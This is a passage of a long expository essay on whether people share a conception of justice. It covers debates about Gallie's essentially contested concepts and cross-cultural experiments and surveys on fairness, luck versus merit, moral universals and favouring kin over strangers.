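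Gallie foresaw two possible effects of recognising that a concept is essentially contested. People might see their opponents as a permanent source of useful criticism, instead of dismissing them as perverse or mad, and the quality of argument might rise. Or they might lose hope of persuading anyone and decide "to cut the cackle, to damn the heretics and to exterminate the unwanted". He answered that people who will reason only if they expect to win outright were never very reasonable, and that a belief can have bad effects and still be true. This defends the truth of his thesis but would be little help to a government deciding whether to teach it in schools.

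### Does a long dispute prove anything?

Many writers now call a concept essentially contested simply because people have argued about it for a long time. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), calls it a mistake to read "essentially" to mean "very". Eugene Garver complains in *Essentially Contested Concepts: The Ethics and Tactics of Argument* that people have used the phrase as a substitute for argument.

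*Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (van der Burg, 2016) gives an example of a heated dispute with an ordinary solution. Two people argue about whether a flower is orange or yellow. Each knows that the other uses the words differently, and each defends his own use. They agree to ask five other people, who all give the same answer, and whoever is in the minority should then give way. Nothing about the concept of orange makes the dispute endless, however long they argue before asking.

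Gallie relies on the openness of the concept of justice, not on the length of disputes about it. Because the concept is open, new circumstances could upset any agreement about justice. But this does not rule out agreement, even one that lasts for a very long time. Pennanen concludes that none of Gallie's seven conditions guarantees an endless dispute on its own, and finds no clear combination that does.

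Van der Burg distinguishes between concepts that are contestable and concepts that people actually contest. He calls a concept essentially contestable if it is appraisive, complex, variously describable and open. People may still stop arguing about such a concept for a time because they have reached a consensus, their government prevents open debate, or they accept an authority, such as a court, that settles its meaning. If he is right, the nature of the concept explains why people can always reopen the dispute about justice, but not whether they will. This is not enough to support the sceptic, because people can share a definition that they might later reconsider.

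Many political disputes also have other causes. Van der Burg notes that parties fight over money, power and particular interests, and that they do not share all their concepts. Few secular parties use the concept of sharia, for example. He thinks Gallie's idea works better for court cases, where lawyers on both sides have to argue about the meaning of the same terms, such as "privacy" or "due care".

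### Relativism and neutrality

Gallie says that no general principle can decide which side uses an essentially contested concept best. Van der Burg thinks this implies that several conceptions of justice can be reasonable, but not that one is better than another only by the standards of a particular group, as relativists hold. Two lawyers may each believe that their interpretation of a constitution is the best one, while admitting that neither has an argument that would compel everyone to agree. Gallie's argument is also compatible with Dworkin's view that one interpretation could be correct.

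Gallie's account is harder to defend as neutral. He lists three descriptions of democracy, which emphasise the majority's power to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of all citizens to become leaders, and continuous participation in politics. Many people in Western countries treat the power to remove governments as indispensable. Gallie calls their claim confused, because without competitive elections a society could still do well on the other two counts, and its government could still respond to public opinion. Anyone who accepts his account has to treat elections as one element to weigh against others, which a defender of elections may refuse to do.

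The same difficulty arises for social justice. Someone like Nozick thinks no amount of good schooling could outweigh the right to property, so he does not regard that right as one feature of a just society that people may rank high or low. Gallie could answer that he is describing the whole dispute, not advising anyone in it. But his description assumes that the parts of the achievement can be ranked against each other, which people who believe in absolute requirements deny.

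Pennanen discusses the related charge that Gallie's idea makes sense only in liberal societies. He agrees that Gallie had liberal sympathies, but denies that a society must be liberal for people to contest concepts in this way. He also rejects John Kekes's objection that the exemplar gives past achievements an unfair advantage over new ones. Gallie expected people to develop the achievement, and they may disagree about which changes are progress.

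### Is the idea incoherent?

In *The incoherence of essentially contested concepts*, Harris argues that nothing could meet Gallie's requirements. He focuses on two, that the parties recognise each other's uses and that they acknowledge a common exemplar. In his view, these requirements either leave too little persistent disagreement, provide enough common ground to end the dispute, or force each party to hold contradictory positions.

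The exemplar seems to create a dilemma. If liberals and socialists both accept one exemplar of justice as authoritative, they should be able to settle their dispute by asking which of them follows it more closely. If they cannot because each sees something different in it, they do not seem to have accepted the same authority. Mutual recognition is also awkward, because each side must insist that its own use of the concept is correct while appreciating the criteria behind uses it rejects.

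But people can accept an authority that does not answer every question. Two musicians may revere the same teacher, one for her precision and the other for her freedom, and the teacher's playing may not show which quality she would have sacrificed for the other. The musicians would have common ground, but not enough to settle their dispute. People can also appreciate an opponent's criteria without accepting his conclusion, as when a judge understands exactly why a colleague dissents but still thinks the colleague is wrong.

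Someone who accepts Gallie's whole theory is at greater risk of contradicting herself. She must believe both that her conception of justice is right and that no argument for it will ever convince everyone. These beliefs contradict each other only if a conception's supporters must be able to prove it to all their opponents for it to be right. Harris's charge is therefore strongest against people who think that universal agreement makes a conception correct.

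Van der Burg drops both conditions that Harris attacks. Citing Waldron, he observes that people in heated political arguments often believe that only their own conception is valid. It would be strange if a concept became essentially contested merely because they noticed they were using different conceptions. But without the exemplar, he needs another way to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one.

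### Does the dispute lie in the concept or in its use?

Pennanen looks for a special structure that could make a concept endlessly contestable, and does not find one. For example, people might share the core of a concept and dispute only its details, but that dispute would be too shallow to be essential. If they also dispute the core, it is hard to explain why they count as using the same concept.

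Pennanen concludes that no concept is essentially contested just because of the kind of concept it is. The kind of dispute Gallie described arises when people use a word to recommend their own solution to an important human problem and try to persuade others to adopt it. They may even have different concepts in mind, but because they are proposing competing answers to the same problem, someone studying the dispute can still group their uses of the word together. This resembles Plunkett and Sundell's account of people negotiating over the meaning of a word, but Pennanen adds that the negotiation is worth having because the people share a problem.

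Van der Burg still attributes the dispute to the concepts themselves. He argues that people can always contest some concepts because those concepts refer to ideals, or to things that people can fully understand only in the light of ideals. Justice fits his view more easily than law does, since people also disagree about whether the concept of law involves an ideal at all.

The sceptic claimed that people lack a common conception of justice because of the nature of the concept. Van der Burg's account supports a weak version of this claim. If Pennanen is right, the claim needs rewriting, because the obstacle is the problems people face and their attempts to persuade one another. Agreement would not necessarily be easier in that case, since people would still have to divide scarce goods even if they stopped using the word "justice".

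### Billions of people and no common exemplar

Gallie's bowlers all learned from the same earlier team, but people who use a word for justice do not all share a common exemplar like this. A Christian may look to the parables of the talents and the vineyard, but many other people do not accept the Gospels as an authority, and the Sanskrit distinction between *niti* and *nyaya* did not come from the Gospels. By Gallie's test, a concept without a common exemplar is confused rather than essentially contested. There would then be several concepts of justice, and some disputes between traditions would be only about what the word means.

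Gallie sees the same problem in art. He admits that there have been different artistic traditions, often quite independent of one another, but answers that in any intelligent discussion it is fairly easy to see which tradition people are treating as the exemplar. This helps two critics of Italian painting, but not a critic of Italian painting and a critic of Chinese painting who each begin from their own tradition. If every discussion has its own exemplar, there may be a separate contested concept of art for each tradition, or group of traditions, that people use as a standard.

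Gallie's answer for democracy is more promising. He says the exemplar in this case could be several historically independent traditions, as long as they are "sufficiently similar". They are similar in that people in all of them have demanded an end to gross inequality. Pennanen reports Andrew Mason's objection that Gallie never makes clear how to tell which traditions are similar enough.

Comparing two traditions requires deciding which similarities matter. If a shared demand for equality is enough, that demand explains why people share a concept of democracy, and the exemplar is no longer needed to explain it. For justice, the obvious similarities to look for would be the ideas of merit and provision, which Gallie expected to find in every morality worthy of the name. But his only evidence is the parables and the example of family life. The phrase "worthy of the name" also makes his claim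 harder to test, since he could exclude a society that lacked one of these ideas by denying that it had a real morality.

Evnine's *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* defends Gallie's theory and treats the exemplar as the key to it. Pennanen groups Evnine with philosophers who think that such disputes are about who belongs to a tradition or is its true successor. This view fits disputes among Christians about who lives a Christian life well. Applied to justice, it would leave out everyone who had never belonged to the tradition, however much they cared about dividing food or land fairly.

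Even a common exemplar might not be enough to ensure that people share a concept, because one thing can be an exemplar of many concepts. Mark Criley raises this objection, and Pennanen accepts it. If the first bowlers were fast, accurate and good at swerving the ball, they could serve as a model for three different games. Criley also suggests that people may not all need to share even one example. One tradition might share some clear cases of injustice with a second, which shares others with a third. Such a chain could connect billions of people, although those at opposite ends might have no clear cases in common.

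Waldron proposed replacing the common exemplar with a common problem. In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002), he considered the argument over the vote recount after the 2000 American presidential election, in which the rule of law was a frequent theme. As Pennanen explains, Waldron suggested that the rule of law is the concept of a solution to a problem that people are not sure how to solve. The rival conceptions are different proposals for solving it.

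A shared problem suits justice better than a common exemplar does, because every society, whatever its history, has to divide the benefits and burdens of living together. Two societies that had never met could both be trying to solve this problem. But as Pennanen notes, people can discuss the same topic without using the same concept. One society might divide its harvest according to what the gods command and another according to what each farmer produced, and both would have a solution without necessarily having the concept of justice.

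The two societies could not meet Gallie's fifth condition before they made contact, since neither would know that anyone disputed its use of a word. Pennanen thinks Gallie may have seen how this could change. In Pennanen's reconstruction, people may begin with different descriptions that do not yet belong to one concept, and bring them together by arguing about them as rival answers. Hare's missionary and the islanders might therefore come to share a contested concept by arguing, even if they did not share one when he landed. They would still need to recognise some of each other's considerations as reasons, and how far people in different societies do so is an empirical question.

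## How far do people around the world agree about what is fair?

In 2018, more than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decided how to divide six dollars between two strangers who had done the same job. The economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden set up this experiment to find out which inequalities people accept. *Fairness Across the World* (2025) reports that people around the world care a good deal about why one stranger has more than the other, but disagree about whether luck is a good enough reason.

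Sen guessed that outsiders with no stake in the flute would still disagree about who should get it, and the experiment comes close to testing this. The people who divided the six dollars had nothing to gain, knew how one worker got the money, and had almost nothing to calculate. Any disagreement among them is therefore unlikely to come from self-interest, ignorance of the case or limited ability to calculate.

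### Dividing six dollars

The economists hired workers through an online labour market to do a short task. They promised each worker a small fee and explained that somebody else would decide the rest of their pay. They then paired the workers and assigned six dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other, but did not pay out the money yet. According to the plan they registered in advance, *Fairness Across the World* (2019), they also told the people deciding the pay that their choices would have real consequences.

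The polling company Gallup found these people, whom the economists call spectators, by interviewing representative samples of at least 1,000 people in each country. Each spectator decided about one pair of workers. As Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) explained in an early presentation of the study, also called *Fairness Across the World*, they adjusted the amounts to local prices and used three versions of the decision:

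| Version | Why one worker has six dollars | What the spectator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery picked that worker | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Merit | That worker was more productive | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Cost | A lottery picked that worker | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 |

In the cost version, half of any money the spectator takes from the lucky worker is lost before it reaches the other worker. Giving both workers the same amount therefore means losing two of the six dollars.

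A computer assigned each spectator to one version at random, which made the three groups alike on average. If spectators in the merit group left more inequality than those in the luck group, the difference between the two versions was the cause. The economists scored each choice by dividing the gap between the two payments by their sum. Leaving everything with one worker scores 1, the middle option scores 0.5, and an equal split scores 0.

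### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes three views about which inequalities are fair. Egalitarians think that neither luck nor performance justifies one person having more than another. Meritocrats accept inequalities due to performance but not those due to luck. Libertarians accept both, provided the procedure was fair.

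Suppose one potter makes six bowls and another makes four. By luck, the first potter's bowls sell for $1 each and the second's for $3, so together they earn $18. An egalitarian would give each potter $9. A meritocrat would divide the money in proportion to the number of bowls each made, giving the first potter $10.80 and the second $7.20. A libertarian would let them keep what they were paid, $6 for the first and $12 for the second. The meritocrat and the libertarian both accept inequality but disagree about who should get more.

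A spectator's single choice does not reveal which view they hold. Someone who leaves the more productive worker with all six dollars could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. The economists therefore estimate how common each view is in a country by comparing groups. For example, 40% of a country's spectators might accept some inequality in the luck version, and 75% might accept some in the merit version. The 25% who split the money equally even in the merit version would count as egalitarians, and the 40% who accept inequality due to luck would count as libertarians. The share of meritocrats would be the difference between 75% and 40%, which is 35%.

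This calculation assumes that nobody accepts inequality due to luck while rejecting inequality due to performance. But someone could hold that view if they thought a lottery gives everyone the same chance while a contest favours people who were born talented. If 5% of the imaginary country thought so, the spectators' choices would look the same, but the true shares would be 20% egalitarian, 35% libertarian and 40% meritocratic.

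The labels are also imprecise. A spectator who moves $1.50 to the unlucky worker is classed as libertarian, even though she has taken a quarter of the winner's money. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most of their respondents held intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or strictly libertarian ones.

A "libertarian" in this sense doesn't have to agree with Nozick, either. Nozick's conception of justice rests on property rights, and the workers had agreed to let somebody else set their pay. Neither worker owned any of the six dollars yet, so a follower of Nozick could split the money equally without violating anyone's property rights.

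### Performance counts for more than luck

In the early presentation, Almås and colleagues reported that the average inequality score was 0.259 higher in the merit version than in the luck version. That is equivalent to about half of all spectators moving one step towards inequality, either from an equal split to the middle option or from the middle option to leaving everything with the winner. The cost of redistribution raised the score by only 0.050, equivalent to one in ten spectators moving one step.

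The small effect of cost makes it harder to base a common conception of justice on the total amount of money people have. If spectators cared only about the total, they would never have redistributed when doing so reduced it. In about two thirds of the countries, Almås and colleagues found no clear sign that this loss made people more willing to accept inequality.

The average effect of performance does not measure how many people are meritocrats, because some of those who accepted more inequality when it was due to performance had already accepted some due to luck. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper column, gives worldwide shares of about 50% for meritocrats, 30% for egalitarians and just under 20% for libertarians. It also gives an average score of 0.366 in the luck version. If fewer than 20% of spectators had accepted any inequality due to luck, the average could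 not have exceeded 0.2. So either the shares are wrong or they are based on a different way of counting libertarians.

The idea that performance justifies more inequality than luck does is the best candidate for a principle that people around the world already share. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden said that acceptance of inequality changes hugely "all over the world" when the cause is performance rather than luck. But the study found the smallest effects in India and China, the two most populous countries. Other economists estimated from its graphs that the effect in China was only about 0.02.

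More than a third of the world's people live in India and China, but only about a tenth of the spectators did. An average that counts every spectator equally would therefore exaggerate how much people worldwide care about the difference between luck and performance.

### Norway and China

In the luck version, spectators in Norway left the least inequality and spectators in China left the most. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release for the study's publication in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance. The libertarian view was also most common in these two countries.

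Countries differed less in the merit version, and their order changed. Spectators in Bangladesh and Tanzania accepted the least inequality due to performance, while those in Vietnam, Estonia and China accepted the most, followed by those in the United States. Chinese and American spectators thus treated the more productive worker in much the same way and disagreed mainly about the lucky one.

Almås and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version. The two countries had very similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Tungodden nevertheless calls Norway meritocratic rather than egalitarian, and points out that few Norwegian sports fans complain about what star athletes earn. This can be consistent with the experiment, since Norway can have more egalitarians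 than the United States and still have more meritocrats than egalitarians.

Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats. The correlation between that share and the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers therefore suggest that meritocracy is a Western idea rather than a global one. But Jordan and Egypt were among the six countries that accepted the least inequality due to luck, and the difference between luck and performance mattered more to people in Turkey and Egypt than to people in Britain or Germany.

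It is also unclear whether people's views shape their institutions or the other way round. In countries with more real-life inequality, spectators also left more inequality in place. Voters may build a welfare state because they dislike inequality due to luck, or they may learn to dislike it by growing up in a welfare state. People who live with great inequality may also come to think it fair because they don't want to believe their society is unjust.

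Spectators in different countries may also have understood the case differently. Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures do not believe in luck, because they see a meaning in every event. A spectator who thinks fate or God chose the lottery winner would have a reason to leave the money alone that a Norwegian meritocrat would not recognise. Both might believe that nobody should profit from mere chance, but disagree about whether anything happens by chance.

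### Approval or reluctance?

Chinese spectators seemed to care little about who had done the better work, which is surprising because China chose its officials by examination for centuries and still selects university students this way. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that many of these spectators were unwilling to interfere. A spectator who changed nothing left one worker with all the money, so reluctance to act looked the same as approval of the inequality.

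To test whether students liked inequality or just disliked interfering, the researchers ran a similar experiment with 337 students at elite Chinese universities and 233 at elite French ones. The workers in each pair shared a bonus of 12 pieces. For half of the students, the winner started with all 12 pieces. For the other half, the winner started with seven and the loser with five. A student who liked inequality would take pieces from the loser in the second case, whereas a student who disliked interfering would leave both splits unchanged.

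Chinese students left the starting split unchanged in 34% of their decisions, and French students in 16%. Students who started with the seven-to-five split almost never changed it to twelve-to-none. Because the researchers assigned the splits at random, this suggests that few students who kept the twelve-to-none split wanted it.

At first, the students' choices matched the earlier findings about China. French students gave the loser about 0.52 pieces more when luck had decided the winner than when performance had. Among Chinese students the difference was only 0.12 pieces, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then removed from the analysis every decision that left the starting split unchanged. The difference grew to 0.83 pieces for the French students and 0.39 for the Chinese students, which was now statistically significant for the Chinese students too.

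However, removing these decisions would make almost any group look more meritocratic, because it also removes the libertarians, who have no reason to change the split. The French difference grew as well. Belguise and colleagues acknowledge another bias. If Chinese students find it harder to go against a starting split, those who did so may have been especially unhappy with it, and their choices may not represent what the others would have wanted.

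Other evidence suggests that not all the reluctant students were libertarians. Libertarians should have been equally common in the two randomly chosen halves, but fewer Chinese students kept the starting split in every scenario when it was twelve and none than when it was only slightly unequal. Some of them apparently accepted a small inequality but not an extreme one. Both the French and the Chinese also gave the loser more when the winner had been tutored before the task, or the loser had faced an obstacle, than when a lottery had decided the winner. They seemed to think an unfair contest was worse than no contest, a distinction that someone who accepted every inequality would not make.

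Belguise and colleagues think the reluctant students lacked a sense of political agency, meaning they were uncomfortable using power over other people and answering for the result. Chinese students whose fathers ran small businesses were about 20 percentage points less likely to keep the starting split than those whose fathers worked in farming. Students who kept it were also more likely to say they had done what the researchers wanted. These are only correlations, and part of the gap between the countries may be due to the French questionnaire requiring students to click on the slider that divided the money before they could go on, which the Chinese one did not.

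The experiment weakens the case for inferring people's conception of justice from what they do. Someone who leaves the money alone may approve of the inequality, respect the lottery, or prefer that somebody else decide. Intervening is also ambiguous, since some French students gave the loser more than the winner, which fits none of the three fairness views and which the researchers describe as rebellious. The experiment cannot be used to correct the figures for China as a whole, because elite students are not typical of the population, and it does not cover India.

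### Disagreement within a country

If Norwegians and Chinese choose differently because they understand luck differently, or because one group is more willing to interfere, their choices may differ more than their conceptions of justice do. These explanations are less plausible for disagreements between two Norwegians, who speak the same language and live under the same institutions. Yet Almås and colleagues describe several Norwegian experiments in which egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians each made up a substantial share, both among students and in the wider population. The 60-country study also found substantial support for the egalitarian and libertarian views in many countries.

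This disagreement within countries supports the sceptic better than the contrast between Norway and China does. If people in one small and fairly equal country do not share a conception of justice, it would be odd to expect the whole world to share one.

Some of the disagreement is related to age and experience. Most Norwegian children in the fifth grade are egalitarians, but from the seventh grade onwards most are meritocrats. Norwegian fifteen-year-olds from families with little education and money are more likely than their peers to be egalitarians. Researchers have also found that a period of unemployment makes people less willing to let others keep their earnings. In an experiment in the United States, children randomly assigned to a full-time preschool at age three or four were more egalitarian than a comparison group more than two years later.

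A ten-year-old Norwegian and her parents may well disagree about what is fair, and she will probably come to share their view as she grows up. Her later view is not necessarily better justified. She may have learned something about justice, or she may have become used to competition and marks at school.

When researchers gave children sweets or money to divide, most three- and four-year-olds kept as much as they could, but by the age of seven or eight most preferred to remove the inequality. This does not establish that everyone shares a sense of fairness before culture intervenes, because nobody in these experiments had earned what was being divided. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians would all split it equally, so a child who does the same could go on to hold any of their views.

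Countries also differ in how adults divide rewards between children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes a study in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the rewards of two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were far more likely to do so. Chinese adults accepted inequality due to luck almost as readily for five-year-olds as for adult workers. Tungodden commented that people's views "start on day one", but the experiment doesn't show this, because adults made the decisions. It does suggest what children in each country might learn from the adults around them.

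### The same standard and different verdicts

People can also agree about what is fair and still disagree about inequality. Two meritocrats may disagree about whether a rich shopkeeper deserves her money because one thinks she worked hard and the other thinks she was lucky that the city later built a station near her shop. They share a standard of fairness but disagree about the facts. A meritocrat and a libertarian who both think she was lucky can still disagree because their standards differ. The two disputes look the same if all we know is that one person in each pair wants to tax the shopkeeper and the other does not.

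The 60-country study measured beliefs of this kind separately. Spectators said how far they agreed that, for example, the rich in their country had simply had more luck in life than the poor. Worldwide, people attributed inequality more to luck than to merit. Almås and colleagues found no correlation between these beliefs and how much inequality a person accepted in the experiment, but both helped predict whether the person wanted the government to reduce inequality. *Fairness Across the World* (2026), an announcement by the researchers' university, NHH, concludes that people with similar ideas about fairness may disagree about redistribution because they explain inequality differently, as in the example of the shopkeeper.

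*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) describes the puzzle that Western countries are more meritocratic but also more sceptical of the rich. The two attitudes are consistent if people in these countries want rewards to depend on performance but doubt that they do.

Mistakes in reasoning can make people seem to disagree more about fairness than they do. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden studied people who had only limited information about why one person earned more than another. A meritocrat then has to guess who performed better. If she ignores the clues, she may treat both people as equally deserving and divide the money equally, as an egalitarian would. If she forgets how often earnings depend on luck, she may take high earnings as proof of good work and leave them unchanged, as a libertarian would. Better information or clearer reasoning could make such people's decisions more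 alike without changing anyone's conception of justice.

Meritocrats agree that performance justifies inequality, but they can still disagree about which differences in performance count. Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, found that people's judgments of merit depend on where a difference in performance came from. One meritocrat may think that a worker who had a better teacher still earned her bonus, while another may think that the teaching was luck.

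### Cases, words and reasons

The experiment did not fully test the claims of Bob and Carla, two of the children in Sen's example. Bob claimed the flute because he was poor, but spectators were not told whether the losing worker was poor. If they had learned that she could not pay her rent, some meritocrats and libertarians might have given her half of the money. Carla claimed the flute because she had made it, whereas the workers had only done a task for somebody else.

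People also seem to use different principles in different settings. A manager may pay bonuses according to performance, treat her employees equally when she assigns parking spaces, and expect a hospital to treat the sickest patients first. Gallie noticed that parents do this too. A view about how to divide six dollars between online workers is therefore only a small part of a conception of justice. Two people may agree on leaving the money with the more productive worker but disagree about which patients a hospital should treat first, or the reverse.

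We can learn even less from the spectators' choices about what the word "just" means, because they could divide the money without using any word for fairness. A Norwegian might share the money out of kindness despite thinking the lottery result fair, while a Chinese spectator might think it unfair but leave it because she thought correcting it was not her job. To find out whether the two disagreed about justice, someone would have to ask them more questions, as Chalmers recommends for disputes that may be verbal. In the survey, people did say whether they thought the economic differences between rich and poor in their country were unfair. But their answers depend on how "unfair" was translated and on what people believed about the rich, as well as on their standards.

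Even if the spectators had all agreed, that would not have made them right, just as the gods' agreement does not make an act holy in Plato's Euthyphro. The number of people who hold each view also doesn't show which view has the better argument. For example, Il Sole 24 Ore's column includes a familiar argument against the meritocratic view, that performance is largely a matter of luck too because people do not choose their talents, parents or schools. A meritocrat who accepted this would have a reason to treat the productive worker like someone who had won a lottery. She might answer that effort is still her own, or that this kind of luck does not cancel what a person deserves.

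## Do people share a list of goods, and can the goods be ranked?

People value courage, loyalty and generosity as well as fairness, and two people who would divide six dollars differently may agree about the other three. So people might share a list of goods even if they have no common conception of fairness.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) proposed such a list in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, where everyone can gain by acting together. They used evolutionary biology and game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) to predict that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

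### Seven morals in the ethnographic record

The researchers tested this prediction on an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies, usually by anthropologists who have lived in them. They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year and knew the language.

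The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the other two thought relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. In 961 of the resulting 962 observations, the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Since seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property, the researchers concluded that none of the 60 societies condemned any of the seven behaviours.

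Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to analyze the texts. They listed words for each moral, such as "clan" for family and "fealty" for deference, and counted how often those words appeared in each paragraph. They then used the earlier hand-coded results to estimate which word counts indicated that a moral was present. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each moral appeared.

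| Moral | People reading, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 societies | Computer, all 256 societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Returning favours | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Deferring to superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fair division | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer found most of the morals more often than human readers did. Part of the difference for bravery comes from the later study's definition, which also counted generosity. But most of the computer's extra findings were mistakes. Human readers had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs used to check the method. The computer picked out 579, of which only 110 were correct. Alfano and colleagues accept that their method overestimates, but they argue that it probably does so by about as much in the other 196 societies,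 so that the true percentages there are close to those in the original 60.

Counting words also cannot show whether a paragraph calls helping your family good or bad, so the claim that no society condemns any of the seven behaviours depends mainly on the 60 societies for which people read the paragraphs. When Alfano and colleagues checked some paragraphs themselves, they found a few apparent counter-examples. The Pashtun encouraged children to steal and admired daring thefts by young men. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting and had no ideal of aggressive masculinity. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one moral has outweighed another. This explanation fits the Pashtun, who praised thieves for their courage, better than it fits the !Kung, whose heroes were healers.

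### How strong is the evidence of agreement?

The coding rules made approval easy to find. Curry and colleagues told the coders that the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Their theory also allows for apparent exceptions, since it predicts that people will condemn cooperative behaviour only when it interferes with some larger form of cooperation. They give the example of a gang of loyal bank robbers. Because almost any behaviour interferes with something, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

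The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this problem in a comment on the article, citing utilitarians who give family ties no special weight and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that their survey had looked for such people and found none, which suggests they are outliers. But the survey could easily have missed them. One paragraph was enough for it to count a whole society as holding a moral value, and ethnographers often describe what is typical of a society rather than what its members dispute. Alfano and colleagues say the archive cannot be used to compare the morals of old and young, men and women, or rich and poor. If an elder told an anthropologist that young people should obey their elders, we would still not know whether the young agreed.

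The researchers chose the seven morals before they read the texts, so they could not discover that some other value was equally common. Bloom thinks hitting someone without reason is a more basic wrong than disrespecting property. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* page leaves open whether sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty are forms of cooperation or there is more to morality than cooperation.

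Fair division, the moral closest to justice, appeared in only nine of the 60 societies, partly because the two authors counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder included ordinary sharing and found fairness in 148 paragraphs where they had not. The study also tended to find more of the seven morals in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so better records might have revealed more fairness. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that most societies lacked the value, but the study also offers little support for the claim that they all had it.

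### The same list and different rankings

People can agree on every item of a list like this and mean very different things by it. The coding instructions counted a group as fair whether it divided its spoils equally or by effort, so the study could not distinguish egalitarians from meritocrats. They also counted both taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises as reciprocity. Nearly every society respected property, but societies differed in who could own what, and some allowed slavery, so a slave owner and someone who thinks slavery is theft can both sincerely say that one should respect property.

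Even people who understand the goods in the same way may rank them differently. Suppose two managers must each choose between hiring her own brother and hiring a better-qualified stranger. Both believe in family loyalty and in impartial fairness. One hires her brother and regrets having to be unfair to the stranger, while the other hires the stranger and regrets having to let her brother down. They share a list of goods but disagree about what a just manager does.

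In another comment on the article by Curry and colleagues, the philosopher David Wong gives an old example of this conflict. Confucius held that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. They disagreed even though they belonged to the same tradition and both took duties to parents very seriously.

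In the University of Oxford's announcement *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, Curry says that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code", but the announcement adds that societies ranked the seven rules differently. Without a common ranking, the two managers could not use the list to decide whom to hire, so "code" is too strong a word. The researchers did not measure the rankings, but they had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. They also found nine passages in which family and group came into conflict. In a supplement, Curry and colleagues summarise an older survey of students and teachers in 20 countries that had a similar result. Values such as benevolence and conformity were close to universal, but people in communal societies gave them higher priority.

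### Strangers against family and friends

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries to measure how people weigh strangers against those closer to them. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000 but had to give it all away to two others with the same standard of living. In one question, they divided the money between a friend and a random stranger from their own country. Other questions replaced the friend with a relative, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Everyone also divided money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

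On average, people gave about 63% of the money to the closer person. About 27% of them always divided it equally, and 6% always gave the closer person everything. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia.

The researchers use a simple model to turn these amounts into weights. Suppose someone gives weight *a* to the friend's interests and weight *b* to the stranger's, and thinks that extra money matters less the more a person already has. If the value of an amount of money is its logarithm, she will choose the friend's share *x* that maximises

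*a* ln(*x*) + *b* ln(1 − *x*).

The best choice is *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If she gives her friend $630, she is acting as though her friend's interests count about 1.7 times as much as the stranger's. Someone who gave the stranger the Ethiopian average would be acting as though the closer person's interests count about 1.2 times as much, and someone who gave the Chinese average would be acting as though they count almost three times as much.

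People agreed much more about the order of their attachments. In 55 of the 60 countries they favoured family members most, and in 42 they favoured friends next. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they asked people when it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save several. The 70,000 responses followed the same general pattern in every country, but the strength of people's preferences varied considerably.

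Most people who favour their family seem to think that they should, and not because they believe their relatives are better people. Cappelen and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The average share they gave the closer person was only 0.6 percentage points lower than among the other respondents. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good also made no clear difference.

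As with views about luck and performance, much of the disagreement is within countries. Differences between countries account for only 8.4% of the variation in people's scores. Some of the rest is error, because many people seem to have confused the two recipients. The researchers reversed the answers of nearly 7% of respondents for this reason, but most results were very similar without the change. The money was also imaginary, which may have made people more generous to strangers.

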